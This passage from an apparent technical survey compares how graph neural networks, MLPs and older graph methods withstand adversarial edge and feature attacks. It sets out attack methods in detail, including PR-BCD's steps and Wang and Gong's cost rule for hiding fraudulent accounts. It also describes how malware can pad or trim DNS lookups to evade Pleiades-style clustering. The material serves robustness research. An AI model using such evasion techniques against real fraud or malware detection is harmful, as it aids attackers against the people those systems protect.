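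The crossing point reflects the GCN's initial lead more than its fragility. Pubmed has the earliest crossing of the four graphs in the 2025 study, yet its GCN lost only 10 points of accuracy at 20%, compared with 25 on Cora and about 16 on each of the Wikipedia networks. The GCN fell behind early because its lead over the MLP was only 2.7 points. With Kipf and Welling's 60 labelled Pubmed papers instead of nearly 2,000, the lead was 7.6 points. Someone with many labels and informative features therefore gains less from using the links, and less tampering can erase that gain.

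The figure for Cora is uncertain because the same attack can have very different effects in different studies. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, also used 10% of nodes for training and a 20% budget for Metattack, but their GCN still classified 74.6% of Cora papers correctly, down from about 81%. That is well above the 63% for Aslan and colleagues' MLP, although the two studies used different versions of Cora. Their results are closer on Pubmed, with accuracies under attack of 74.1% and 77.2%.

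The choice of attack also matters. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Min-Max, another attack on overall accuracy, in *GJDNet*. Changing 5% of edges lowered their GCN's accuracy on Cora only from 83.3% to 82.5%, while Zügner and Günnemann's GCN lost nearly eight points on Cora-ML at the same budget. Measuring with a weak attack therefore overestimates the crossing point.

These crossing points also apply only to models trained on the attacked graph. In Zügner and Günnemann's tests, a GCN trained before the attack lost only two percentage points of accuracy. An attack designed for a model with fixed weights, however, would choose different edges and do more harm.

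### Graphs in which linked nodes differ

On a heterophilous graph, an MLP can outperform a GCN before any attack. In the two-class averaging example with a quarter of each node's neighbours in its own class, a node with two neighbours has an average value of zero after one layer, because averaging cancels out the feature that identified its class. If most nodes were like this, a single-layer GCN that relied on these averages would do no better than guessing, even with no edges changed, while an MLP would classify every node correctly.

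Chameleon and Squirrel don't behave this way, despite their low homophily. The GCN beat the MLP by 19 points on Chameleon and 25 on Squirrel when the graphs were clean, and still led by 3 and 9 points after a fifth of the edges had changed. The links are evidently informative even though they mostly join different classes, and the page features are weak, since the MLP reached only 34% on Squirrel with five classes. But the links barely helped the GCN on the Squirrel pages that Aslan and colleagues selected for targeted attacks. On those pages, the GCN scored 30.6% and the MLP 28.8% before any edge had changed, with a spread of about two points between runs.

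The kind of edge an attacker adds also depends on the graph. Cui and colleagues measured the feature similarity of linked nodes before and after Min-Max attacks. The attacks linked dissimilar nodes on homophilous graphs and similar nodes on heterophilous ones. This agrees with the dating-network example, in which the attacker links women to women. A low homophily score therefore doesn't show that a GNN is safe from edge attacks or that an MLP would be the better choice, so one has to train both models and compare them.

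### Architectures under the same attack

GNNs don't all fall behind the MLP at the same point. In Aslan and colleagues' experiments, a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, behaved much like the GCN. At 20%, it had fallen below the MLP on Cora and Pubmed and was only 0.4 points above it on Chameleon. GPRGNN, a GNN based on the PageRank algorithm, stayed above the MLP on all four graphs. At 20%, its accuracy was 69.2% on Cora, six points above the MLP, and 86.7% on Pubmed, two points above.

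GPRGNN first computes class scores H from each node's own features, as an MLP does, and only then spreads them along the edges:

Z = γ_0 H + γ_1 ÂH + γ_2 Â²H + …

Training sets the weights γ. If the links are misleading, training can raise γ_0 and shrink the other weights, which turns the model back into an MLP. This may explain why GPRGNN did not fall below the MLP. The reason may also be that Metattack uses a linearised GCN, rather than GPRGNN, to choose its changes. An attack designed for GPRGNN might do more damage.

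In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared eight architectures under Metattack, retraining each model on the attacked graph. The following table gives their accuracies in percent on Cora and on Amazon Photo, a network of products that customers buy together, before the attack and after 10% of edges were changed.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, 10% | Photo, clean | Photo, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.5 | 64.6 | 87.0 | 60.9 |
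| ChebNet | 59.3 | 52.7 | 49.2 | 33.9 |
| SGC | 72.3 | 60.2 | 91.6 | 69.1 |
| GAT | 75.5 | 64.7 | 91.7 | 70.5 |
| APPNP | 76.2 | 66.0 | 92.1 | 80.2 |
| AirGNN | 76.6 | 67.6 | 87.5 | 69.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 66.2 | 60.3 | 65.1 | 48.8 |
| GIN | 70.2 | 60.5 | 29.6 | 27.4 |

Like GPRGNN, APPNP computes scores from a node's own features and then spreads them, but it mixes a fixed share of the node's own scores back in at every step. AirGNN adjusts that share for each node. ChebNet combines information from several distances in each layer, and SGC is a GCN without the nonlinear function between layers.

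Wu and colleagues conclude that APPNP and AirGNN resist attacks well and that GraphSAGE and GIN are highly vulnerable. They rank the models mainly by accuracy after the attack, so the ranking also reflects how accurate each model was before it. On Cora, AirGNN's lead over the GCN was 3.0 points before the attack and 3.1 points after it. GraphSAGE lost 5.9 points, less than any other model in the table. The evidence that APPNP is robust is much stronger on Amazon Photo, where the attack increased its lead over the GCN from 5 points to 19.

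Other figures suggest that some of the models were poorly trained. GIN scored only 29.6% on clean Amazon Photo, which has eight classes, so an attack had little accuracy left to remove. The GCN's 73.5% on clean Cora is ten points below the result of Aslan and colleagues. Metattack computes its changes on what is essentially SGC, so SGC should lose a lot of accuracy. It had the largest loss on Cora, but on Pubmed its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.3% as the attack grew stronger, while the GCN lost five points. The comparison also lacks a feature-only model, so it can't show which of these GNNs remained worth using.

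In both studies, models that compute scores from a node's own features before spreading them across the graph held up comparatively well. The effect of depth is less certain. When Wu and colleagues trained GCNs on a fixed 10% of Cora, accuracy under attack rose and then fell as they added layers. When they gave deeper models more labels, those models did better, but the extra labels would probably have helped shallow models too.

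### Large graphs

Metattack doesn't scale to large networks because it needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, and a network with a million nodes has 500 billion pairs. Zügner and Günnemann put the practical limit on an ordinary graphics card at about the size of Pubmed, whose 19,717 papers form 194 million pairs. Even on Pubmed they used a less demanding approximation of the attack, which changed 5% of the edges and raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%.

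Projected randomised block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which Geisler and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids storing them all. It works as follows.

1. The attacker draws a random block of node pairs, perhaps a million, and ignores the rest for the moment.
2. Each pair in the block gets a number p between 0 and 1, which states how far to flip its edge. The model runs on a graph with fractional edges, A_uv + p_uv(1 − 2A_uv).
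3. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for these numbers only and moves them in the direction that does more damage.
4. If the numbers add up to more than the budget, the attacker lowers them until they fit. With a budget of 2, for example, the values 1, 0.9 and 0.7 become 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5.
5. Pairs whose numbers have dropped to about zero leave the block, new random pairs replace them, and the process repeats from step 2.
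6. At the end, the attacker treats each p as a probability, draws several sets of whole edge flips and keeps the most damaging set within the budget.

Memory use now depends on the size of the block and the number of existing edges, instead of the number of possible edges. However, the attacker examines only a small sample of those possible edges. In a network with a million nodes, a block of a million pairs has a one in 500,000 chance of containing any particular pair. The method can still succeed because the attacker rarely needs one particular edge. If a tenth of the nodes would make a harmful neighbour for some target, a random sample will contain many of them.

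In its basic form, PR-BCD attacks a model with fixed weights, so its results are not directly comparable with the poisoning results for Metattack. *TrustGLM* (2025) applied it to systems that combine graphs with language models. One of them, GraphPrompter, lost only 0.98% of its accuracy on OGB-Products, a network of Amazon products. This is weak evidence about large graphs in general, because GraphPrompter also reads product descriptions and may have made little use of the links. *TrustGLM* also found that systems that rely more on links suffered more when an attacker changed them.

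Ma and colleagues instead got around the size limit on attacks by shrinking the graphs. They cut the Amazon product network to 12,011 products and Tape-arxiv23, a network of recent computer-science papers, to 13,167 papers. When Metattack changed 20% of the edges, a GCN with simple word-based features lost about 2 points on the products and 7 on the papers. Both samples average fewer than four links per node, so they may not behave like the full networks.

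### When a language model reads the text

Most of the results so far rely on crude features, such as a list of which words occur in a paper. Many networks, called text-attributed graphs, have a full text for each node, and a language model can turn that text into much better features. Better features help both the GNN and the feature-only model, so the attack strength at which the GNN becomes the less accurate of the two could rise or fall.

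Ma and colleagues measured the effect on GNNs by combining eight language-model methods with three GNN architectures and comparing each combination with the same GNN on simple word-based features. The attacks changed the graph before training but not the text. TAPE, one of the strongest methods, uses GPT-3.5 to predict a text's class and explain the prediction. A smaller language model then turns the text and the explanation into features. The table shows accuracy in percent after Metattack changed 20% of edges.

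| Graph | GCN, word features | GCN, TAPE | GraphSAGE, word features | GraphSAGE, TAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.6 | 78.0 | 75.8 | 78.2 |
| Pubmed | 74.1 | 84.9 | 80.1 | 94.1 |
| Products (sample) | 63.8 | 84.3 | 59.5 | 85.9 |
| Tape-arxiv23 (sample) | 51.0 | 71.3 | 51.6 | 73.7 |

The better features raised accuracy under attack in every case and reduced the share of clean accuracy lost. On Pubmed the GCN lost 14% of its clean accuracy with word features and 9% with TAPE. GraphSAGE with TAPE lost less than 1% on every graph except Cora. The gains were among the largest on Tape-arxiv23, whose papers date from 2023 or later, after GPT-3.5's training data ended, so they probably don't come from GPT-3.5 having been trained on the answers.

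The study has no feature-only model, so it cannot give a crossing point, but a rough estimate is possible for Pubmed. Aslan and colleagues' MLP scored 84.4% there with simple word features, while the GCN with TAPE features scored 84.9% under attack. If TAPE's features improved an MLP by even one point, it would beat the attacked GCN, and the improvement is probably much larger. GraphSAGE, which gives a node's own features separate weights, kept 94.1% accuracy with a fifth of the edges changed, which suggests that the text alone identifies most nodes' classes. The GCN reached only about 93% on the clean graph, so an MLP with TAPE features might match or beat it even before any attack.

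On Cora, however, the attacked GCN could stay ahead of an MLP. With features from E5-Large, a smaller language model, the GCN reached 80.6% with a fifth of the edges changed. To match that, an MLP would have to gain about 17 points over its result with word features. Which model does better depends on how much of the information in the links the text already contains.

When the features are strong, it also matters less if a GNN falls behind the MLP early. With word features, a GCN that falls behind on Pubmed can end up several points below the MLP. With TAPE features, the changed edges barely affect GraphSAGE's accuracy, so someone who keeps using the links loses little accuracy. The choice of architecture then matters more than whether to use the links, since the GCN was nine points less accurate than GraphSAGE on the attacked Pubmed graph.

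Text does not protect every GNN, though. *Rethinking Message Passing as Retrieval for Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2026) reports that the accuracy of GCN and GAT collapsed on four text-attributed graphs under SGA, a test-time edge attack. According to Ma and colleagues, SGA concentrates its changes around chosen target nodes, which makes it a harder test than changes spread over the whole graph. Relying on text also exposes models to attacks on the text itself. In *ZeroGAR* (2026), such attacks reduced accuracy by about 21% for models in which a language model processes the text directly, compared with 8% for models that predict with a GNN.

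## Edge attacks on older graph methods

Comparing a GNN with an MLP can't show whether the weakness comes from the neural network or from the use of edges. Older graph methods help separate the two because most use edges without a neural network. If edge attacks defeat these methods too, replacing a GNN with one of them will not remove the problem.

### Random walks through false links

DeepWalk gives similar vectors to nodes that often appear close together on its random walks, and a logistic regression then predicts each node's class from its vector. DeepWalk doesn't use the words in a paper, so the predictions depend entirely on the links.

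An attacker can divert the walks by adding links. If a paper has two links and the attacker adds four false ones, two thirds of the walks that leave the paper start along a false link.

Zügner and colleagues used Nettack, their attack on a linearised GCN, to choose edge changes and then retrained DeepWalk on the altered graph. On Cora, the share of targets that DeepWalk classified correctly fell from 82% to 2%, while the GCN's fell from 90% to 1%. DeepWalk doesn't use the words in the papers, so the damage doesn't depend on how a GCN processes features. Adding random links to papers of other classes also reduced accuracy, more for DeepWalk (to 46%) than for the GCN (to 61%).

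The column network, a GNN, was the most resistant of the three models that Zügner and colleagues tested. Under attack, it still classified 17% of targets correctly on Cora, 20% on Citeseer and 47% on the political blogs, compared with 2%, 1% and 6% for DeepWalk. However, Nettack's surrogate approximates neither model, and attacks can have odd effects on models they weren't designed for. On the blogs, an influencer attack raised DeepWalk's share of correctly classified targets from 63% to 91%.

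### An attack on the vectors themselves

DeepWalk learns its vectors with a shallow neural network from language processing, so these results don't fully rule out neural networks as the cause. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, designed an attack around a version of DeepWalk that needs no network. It relies on an earlier proof that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk amounts to factorising the matrix log(max(M, 1)), where

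M = vol(A)/(T·b) · (P + P² + … + P^T) · D⁻¹, with P = D⁻¹A

P contains the probabilities of moving from one node to another in one step, and its powers contain those for longer walks. T is the largest distance along a walk at which two nodes still count as close together, b is a training setting, D has the degrees on its diagonal, and vol(A) is the sum of all degrees. A singular value decomposition splits the matrix into components of decreasing size, and the K largest give each node a vector of K numbers. The vectors lose the information in the remaining components, whose sizes are the singular values σ. The attacker therefore tries to maximise

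L = √(σ²_{K+1} + σ²_{K+2} + …)

Repeating the decomposition for every possible edge would take too long. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead solve Au = λDu once, which gives eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors u from which they can estimate the singular values. Adding an edge between nodes i and j changes an eigenvalue by about

Δλ = 2u_i·u_j − λ(u_i² + u_j²)

and deleting one changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose an eigenvector has the entry +x for the papers in one group and −x for those in another, and its eigenvalue is 0.9. A new link within a group raises the eigenvalue by 0.2x², whereas a link between the groups lowers it by 3.8x², a change 19 times as large. Links between groups thus do far more to disturb the pattern that separates them. The estimated loss for 20,000 candidate edges on Cora had a correlation of 0.90 with the true loss, compared with 0.11 for a gradient-based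 estimate.

To attack single nodes, Bojchevski and Günnemann estimated how each edge change would alter the target's vector and its predicted class. They targeted each paper in Cora and allowed as many edge changes as the paper had links, plus three. The attack caused 78% of the papers to be misclassified on average, compared with 34% for random changes. Papers with many links were again harder to attack. In a separate attack on the whole network of political blogs, adding 6% more edges lowered classification performance by more than 23%.

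*Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (2021) also uses eigenvalues to attack DeepWalk. It extends the attack to LINE, a related method that it treats as DeepWalk with T = 1.

Bojchevski and Günnemann also removed the edges that their attack on DeepWalk ranked highest, then trained several other methods on the same altered graphs. The table shows the change in F1 score, a measure of classification quality, in percent.

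| Graph and share of edges removed | DeepWalk | Spectral embedding | Label propagation | GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 3.1% | −3.97 | −2.11 | −5.78 | −3.34 |
| Cora, 6.3% | −4.71 | −4.57 | −8.95 | −2.33 |
| Citeseer, 6.8% | −5.73 | −3.58 | −4.99 | −2.21 |
| Citeseer, 13.6% | −11.47 | −4.57 | −6.27 | −8.61 |

Label propagation and spectral embedding, which don't use neural networks, both performed worse under attack in every test. Label propagation's performance fell more than the GCN's in three of the four tests. But the GCN's results are erratic. On Cora, its performance fell less after 500 deletions than after 250, and a simpler attack that deleted 250 central edges reduced it by 6.33%. The table is therefore better evidence that all these methods are vulnerable than it is for ranking their robustness.

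### Fraudulent accounts and belief propagation

Security companies used belief propagation to find malware and fraudulent accounts before GNNs became common. The full method isn't guaranteed to settle on an answer when the graph contains cycles. Gatterbauer (2015), in *The Linearization of Belief Propagation on Pairwise Markov Random Fields*, describes an approximation that replaces it with a system of linear equations. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, attacked a version that repeats the update

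p ← q + w·A·p

Here q holds the starting scores, which are positive for known fraudulent accounts, negative for known normal ones and zero for the rest. The method adds the neighbours' scores, multiplied by a small weight w, to each account's starting score. An account with a negative final score is classified as normal.

The attacker controls some fraudulent accounts and wants them to pass as normal at the lowest total cost. Wang and Gong alternate between updating the scores and choosing edges for each target account. The attack favours adding a link to an account v with a negative score if

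μ · w · |p_v| > cost of the link

where μ is the importance that the attacker gives to evasion. With Wang and Gong's settings of μ = 1,000, w = 0.01 and a cost of 1, any account that scores below −0.1 is worth linking to. By the same rule, the attack favours cutting links to accounts that score above +0.1.

Wang and Gong tested the attack on a Twitter network of 21 million users, treating suspended accounts as fraudulent, and on three smaller networks to which they added artificial fraudsters by copying the normal users and their links. The attacker could change up to 20 links for each of 100 target accounts that the method had detected. When all links were assumed equally hard to change and the targets were chosen at random, the method missed 85% of the targets on Twitter and between 78% and 100% on the other networks. Random changes hid at most 6% of the targets. The attack was weakest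 on a Facebook network, where users average 44 links, compared with 11 on the Enron email network, so 20 changes affect a smaller share of each neighbourhood.

Equal costs are unrealistic, because a fraudster can link two of his own accounts more easily than he can befriend a stranger. Wang and Gong therefore also set a cost of 1 for links between fraudulent accounts, 10 for links to hacked normal accounts and 100 for links to other normal accounts. The method still missed 82% of the targets on Twitter. The 1,855 changes cost about 14 each on average, so few of them can have had a cost of 100.

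Wang and Gong also compared their attack with Nettack on the Facebook network, again with 20 changes per target. This time the targets were a connected group of accounts, which is easier to hide than randomly chosen accounts. The table gives the percentage of fraudulent targets that each method missed.

| Detection method | No attack | Nettack | Wang and Gong's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5 | 64 | 54 |
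| LINE | 1 | 58 | 85 |
| Random walk | 3 | 33 | 92 |
| Belief propagation | 1 | 28 | 92 |
| Linearised belief propagation | 0 | 22 | 94 |
| Belief propagation with learned edge weights | 0 | 13 | 93 |

The GCN looks like the weakest method under Nettack but the strongest under Wang and Gong's attack. Wang and Gong suggest that the GCN resisted their attack because it uses more complex relationships in the graph. But they chose the edges to fool linearised belief propagation, so their attack should work less well on a GCN anyway. Learning edge weights gave almost no protection, even though this method assigns low weights to links between accounts it places in different classes.

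A fairer comparison uses the more damaging attack for each method. These attacks hide 64% of targets from the GCN and 94% from linearised belief propagation, which suggests that the older method is at least as vulnerable. The gap may be partly due to differences between the attacks, since Nettack has to preserve the degree distribution and Wang and Gong's attack does not. Later attacks such as PR-BCD might also do more damage to the GCN than Nettack did.

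### Hiding malware in DNS data

*Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (Chen, Monrose and colleagues, 2017) studied attackers who could change only the behaviour of machines they had already infected. Some malware generates long lists of domain names and tries them until one connects to its operator. Most of the names don't exist, so the infected machines produce many failed lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates domain names into network addresses. Pleiades, a commercial detection system, builds a graph that links machines to the names they failed to find. It groups names that the same machines looked up, and a classifier identifies the malware family from the spelling of the names in each group.

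In the first attack, an infected machine looks up an extra harmless-looking name for every name on its list. If only the infected machines look up the new names, each new name has exactly the same edges as a malicious one, so no method that uses only the edges can tell the two apart. The groups then contain both malicious and harmless-looking names, and the classifier can no longer identify them by their spelling.

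Chen and colleagues rebuilt Pleiades and ran it on data from a telecommunications company with about 262,000 machines a day. With spectral clustering, the attack raised the share of mislabelled malware groups from 0.4% to 100%. It cut the share labelled correctly from 80% to 2% with community discovery, which looks for densely connected parts of a graph, and from 89% to 0.8% with node2vec, a variant of DeepWalk. The attack works without access to the company's data, and it attracts little extra attention because 91% of the infected machines already made more failed lookups than 95% of all machines.

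The second attack removes edges, so that the malware's names form a group too small for the clustering to separate. One family used 618 names on ten machines. Spectral clustering with 35 dimensions no longer separated the group once the attacker cut the list to 380 names, even if all ten machines still tried every remaining name. With 200 dimensions, the attacker had to go down to 60 names, which leaves the malware fewer ways to reach its operator. Community discovery was much harder to evade, because the attacker would have needed a separate list for each machine. So the difficulty of an attack can vary greatly among older methods, and even between settings of the same method. Chen and colleagues did not test a GNN, so their results show that edge attacks work against methods without a neural network, but not whether a GNN would have done better.

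### Does label propagation limit the damage?

Label propagation has a possible advantage over a GCN because it passes on votes for classes instead of features. With a plain average in place of the degree weights, its update for node v is

F_v ← α · (mean of the neighbours' F) + (1 − α) · Y_v

With two classes, Y_v is +1 for a node with the target's true label, −1 for one with the other label and 0 for an unlabelled node. If all votes start between −1 and +1, they stay in that range, because the update only takes averages.

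Suppose α is 0.9 and an unlabelled target has two neighbours with votes of +1. One false neighbour with a vote of −1 lowers the target's score from 0.9 to 0.3, and a second produces a tie. The third gives

0.9 · (1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/5 = −0.18

and the prediction flips. In the earlier averaging example, where a node's feature score could be as low as −4, a single false link was enough.

The advantage shrinks when the correct neighbours are unlabelled, because their votes are weaker. If two correct neighbours each have a vote of +0.3, adding one labelled neighbour with a vote of −1 moves the target's score to 0.9·(0.3 + 0.3 − 1)/3, or −0.12. On Cora, most neighbours are unlabelled.

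Degree weights can also give a false neighbour more influence, because they multiply neighbour u's vote on target v by 1/√(d_v·d_u), where d_v and d_u are the two nodes' degrees. Suppose a target now has three links, two to correct neighbours with 16 links each and one to a false neighbour with two. The votes of +1, +1 and −1 then contribute 0.14, 0.14 and −0.41 to the target's score, so one false link is again enough to outweigh the correct ones. Even in the best case, a target with d correct neighbours can withstand at most d false links, and Zügner and colleagues allowed d + 2 changes.

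Experiments provide little evidence on whether bounded votes help. Bojchevski and Günnemann tested label propagation only by deleting edges, so their results don't show how it copes with false neighbours. Wang and Gong's comparison is more relevant because it includes a random-walk method that also spreads scores from labelled nodes, and the attacks mostly added links. That method missed fewer fraudulent accounts than the GCN under Nettack (33% against 64%) but more under the attack on belief propagation (92% against 54%). However, each account in the random-walk method splits its score among its neighbours and adds up what it receives, so a well-connected account can build up a large score. A direct test would add false links to the same targets for label propagation and a GCN, using an attack designed for each.

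## Attacks through the features, on models with and without a graph

An attacker can change an MLP's predictions by altering the features, but not by altering the edges. If the attacker changes the inputs each model uses, the comparison therefore has to start with how well feature-only models withstand changes to their features.

### Models without a graph

A linear classifier for two classes, such as logistic regression, gives an item with features x the score

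s(x) = w·x + b

and chooses the class by the sign of the score. Suppose the attacker can change every feature by at most ε. The most damaging change to an item with a positive score is

x' = x − ε · sign(w)

Moving each feature by ε in the direction that reduces a linear model's score lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). Each feature moves only slightly, but the effects add up. With 1,000 features whose weights are 0.1 or −0.1, a change of 0.01 in each feature lowers the score by 1. If the features record which words occur in a text, the attacker instead adds or removes the few words with the largest weights.

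The score of an MLP is not linear, but near x the gradient takes the place of w:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

L is the model's loss for the true class y. The gradient changes as x moves, so projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many small steps. After each step, it brings x back within the budget if necessary and recomputes the gradient.

Neither formula works directly on decision trees. A tree applies tests, such as whether an income exceeds 30,000, and gives the same score to all items with the same results. A small change in income has no effect unless it crosses a threshold, where the score jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the features. An attacker who knows the thresholds can instead search for those that take the smallest changes to cross. An attacker who sees only the predictions can start from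 an item that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original item, keeping only the steps after which the model is still wrong. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) develops attacks of this second, decision-based kind for structured data.

Researchers knew of these weaknesses before anyone attacked a GNN. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade support vector machines. Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014) that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph found in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2016) that tree ensembles were vulnerable too, by writing the search over thresholds as an integer program.

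In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) ran five attacks on logistic regression, an MLP and two transformers, using eleven tabular datasets. Before the attacks, accuracy across the datasets ranged from 64% to 94% for logistic regression and from 67% to 97% for the MLP. They scaled numerical features to between 0 and 1 and tried budgets ε from 0.01 to 1. On a dataset about electricity, all the attacks had high success rates, and even the usually weak Carlini-Wagner attack reached nearly 100% against logistic regression, the MLP and one transformer. On the purely numerical datasets, logistic regression was the most vulnerable model. Part of that difference may arise because He and colleagues' formula for success also counts items that a model misclassified before the attack.

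These budgets are often unrealistically large. For PGD and two related attacks, success most often levelled off at ε = 0.3, almost a third of each feature's range. On the Adult dataset, which describes people, nearly every row these attacks produced was a statistical outlier. Changing a yes-or-no column for marital status by 0.3 also gives a value that no real person could have. The budgets may not have been uniform, because PGD moved the Adult rows by an average distance of 4.42 against the MLP, while changing all 105 columns by 0.3 gives a distance of only 3.07. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest overall change that crosses the decision boundary, produced outliers in only 20% to 46% of cases.

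*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) extends such tests to TabPFN v2 and TabICL, which classify new rows by taking labelled rows as input along with them. The paper measures only the share of positive items that a model still identifies correctly under attack, so its results cannot be compared with accuracy over all classes.

### When averaging dampens a change and when it spreads it

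A GNN also uses features, but if an attacker changes only the target's own features, those of its neighbours can outweigh the change, as in the earlier averaging example. Ma and colleagues found some evidence of this when they altered texts before training. Among GNNs with simple word features, the largest relative loss of accuracy was 7.93% under the text attacks, compared with 15.49% under Metattack. They suggest that averaging over neighbours softened the text changes. However, some GNNs with language-model features became more accurate after the attack, so the text changes may have been weak.

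*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) compares a text attack, an edge attack and a combination of the two. The table shows the percentage accuracy of four GNNs with word-frequency features on one of the paper's datasets.

| Model | No attack | Text only | Edges only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-GCN | 86.7 | 84.4 | 79.1 | 70.9 |
| GIN | 85.9 | 84.4 | 77.0 | 63.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 85.0 | 73.9 | 76.4 | 54.7 |
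| TAGCN | 87.3 | 85.5 | 83.4 | 73.9 |

GraphSAGE lost 11 points to the text attack, while the other models lost about two points or less. This fits its design, which gives a node's own features separate weights and so makes it harder for the neighbours' features to offset them. Every model also lost more to the combined attack than to the two separate attacks added together. A likely reason is that intact links usually compensate for misleading text, and intact text for misleading links, but the combined attack changes both.

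Systems that combine graphs with language models show a similar pattern. *TrustGLM* reports that the ones that rely more on text tend to be more vulnerable to text attacks. GraphTranslator, which makes more use of the graph, was relatively resistant. The text attack TextHoaxer succeeded against it in 24% of cases on Cora and 15% on a product network.

Averaging can also help an attacker who wants to harm many nodes. In an MLP, changing one paper's words affects one prediction, whereas in a GCN the change also reaches the papers linked to it. The total weight of paper u in one GCN layer is the sum of column u of Â. For a hub with 99 links to papers that have three links each, this sum is

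99/√(100·4) + 1/100 = 4.96

For a paper whose only link is to such a hub, the column sum is 1/2 + 1/√(2·100), or 0.57. In an MLP it is 1 for every paper. The mean of the GCN's column sums across a whole graph is at most 1, so averaging over neighbours shifts influence towards hubs without increasing the total. An attacker who can edit a hub therefore has more influence than against an MLP, while one who can edit only a poorly connected paper has less.

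### The most damaging pattern of feature changes

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who can edit every node. In a linearised GCN with L layers, a feature change ΔX alters the scores by Â^L ΔX W. The attacker wants to make this change as large as possible in the norm ‖·‖₂, while the squares of all the feature changes add up to at most γ. The best choice is

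ΔX* = √γ · v wᵀ, with v_i = √d̃_i / √(Σ_j d̃_j)

Here w is the unit vector in feature space that the weights W amplify most. The solution's first factor, v, depends only on the degrees and sets the size of the change at each node, while its second factor, w, depends only on the weights and determines which features to change. A paper with 99 links gets changes five times as large as a paper with three, because √(100/4) = 5.

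The square roots come from the GCN's averaging. If every node u has the value √d̃_u, one round of averaging gives node v the value

Σ_u √d̃_u / √(d̃_v · d̃_u) = d̃_v / √d̃_v = √d̃_v

where the sum covers v and its neighbours. This pattern therefore passes through any number of layers unchanged. No other pattern can grow, and most shrink. The weights W likewise amplify no direction more than w, so dividing the budget among several patterns can't do better than spending all of it on this one.

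For logistic regression, which uses no edges, the same calculation gives a score change of ΔX W. The largest change possible within the budget is the same as for the linearised GCN with the same weights, so by this measure the edges do not affect the worst damage. They do make the attack harder, because the changes to different nodes have to reinforce one another when the GCN averages them. Against logistic regression, the attacker can distribute the changes over the nodes in any way and still reach the maximum. In practice the two models would learn different weights and have different margins, so equal score changes may not cause the same number of errors.

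Mafi and colleagues tested their attack, SepAttack, on ordinary two-layer GCNs, which include the nonlinear function. They compared it with PGD and with a single gradient step, allowing each attack a total change of √γ = 10. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

| Graph | Features | Clean accuracy (%) | SepAttack | Single step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | words, 0 or 1 | 82.6 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 23.0 |
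| Citeseer | words, 0 or 1 | 74.6 | 12.5 | 18.1 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | continuous | 85.5 | 57.4 | 50.0 | 76.2 |
| Pubmed | continuous | 86.1 | 43.7 | 47.8 | 64.1 |

PGD did more damage than SepAttack on all four graphs. SepAttack is optimal only for a simplified problem, which leaves out the nonlinear function and maximises how far the scores move instead of the number of errors. The simplified problem also allows fractional changes to word features. On Cora, the budget would allow 100 whole-word changes, but the attack spreads it over 3.9 million entries, typically changing each by about 0.005, which nobody could do by editing a paper.

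SepAttack is much less effective when it changes whole words. Changing five words in a target's own text flipped the predictions for 23.0% of the chosen, correctly classified targets on Cora and 19.5% on Citeseer, compared with 19.5% and 10.5% for Nettack using only word changes. SepAttack took about 5 milliseconds per target on Cora, while Nettack took 352.

Mafi and colleagues also tried replacing v with random numbers, which can be positive or negative. The loss fell from 17.2 points to 1.5 on Cora and from 57.4 to 11.2 on Cora-ML, because uncoordinated changes mostly cancel out when the GCN averages them. Changing all nodes equally did only 3 to 10 points less damage than the full attack, so pushing the features of all nodes in the same direction matters more than matching the size of each change to the node's degree.

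How well these attacks transfer to other models depends on the features. On the graphs with continuous features, changes designed for a GCN did 97% to 104% as much damage to four other GNNs. On Cora and Citeseer, the figure was 20% to 73%, because different architectures learned different directions w. PGD transferred better than SepAttack on those two graphs.

The results also depend heavily on how the GCN was trained. In the experiment above, which used 10% of the papers for training, SepAttack reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora to 65.4%. With Kipf and Welling's 140 training papers, it reduced accuracy to 16.0% at the same budget, although both models scored about 83% on clean data. Halving the number of labels seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Mafi and colleagues raised accuracy from 16.0% to 41.3% by penalising score changes along ΔX* during training, but they tested this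 defence only against SepAttack.

On three small heterophilous web graphs, SepAttack did more damage on average than PGD. On the Wisconsin graph, SepAttack raised the error rate from 47.1% to 73.7%, while PGD raised it to 65.9%. However, the theorem may not apply to these graphs. It assumes a normalisation under which the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is always 1 for an undirected graph, but Mafi and colleagues report values between 2.2 and 2.3 for the normalised matrices of these graphs.

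### An MLP and GNNs under the same feature budget

In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker the same feature budget against an MLP and several GNNs. They computed certificates rather than running attacks. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters a given prediction. They measured certified accuracy, the share of nodes that a model classifies correctly and that have a certificate.

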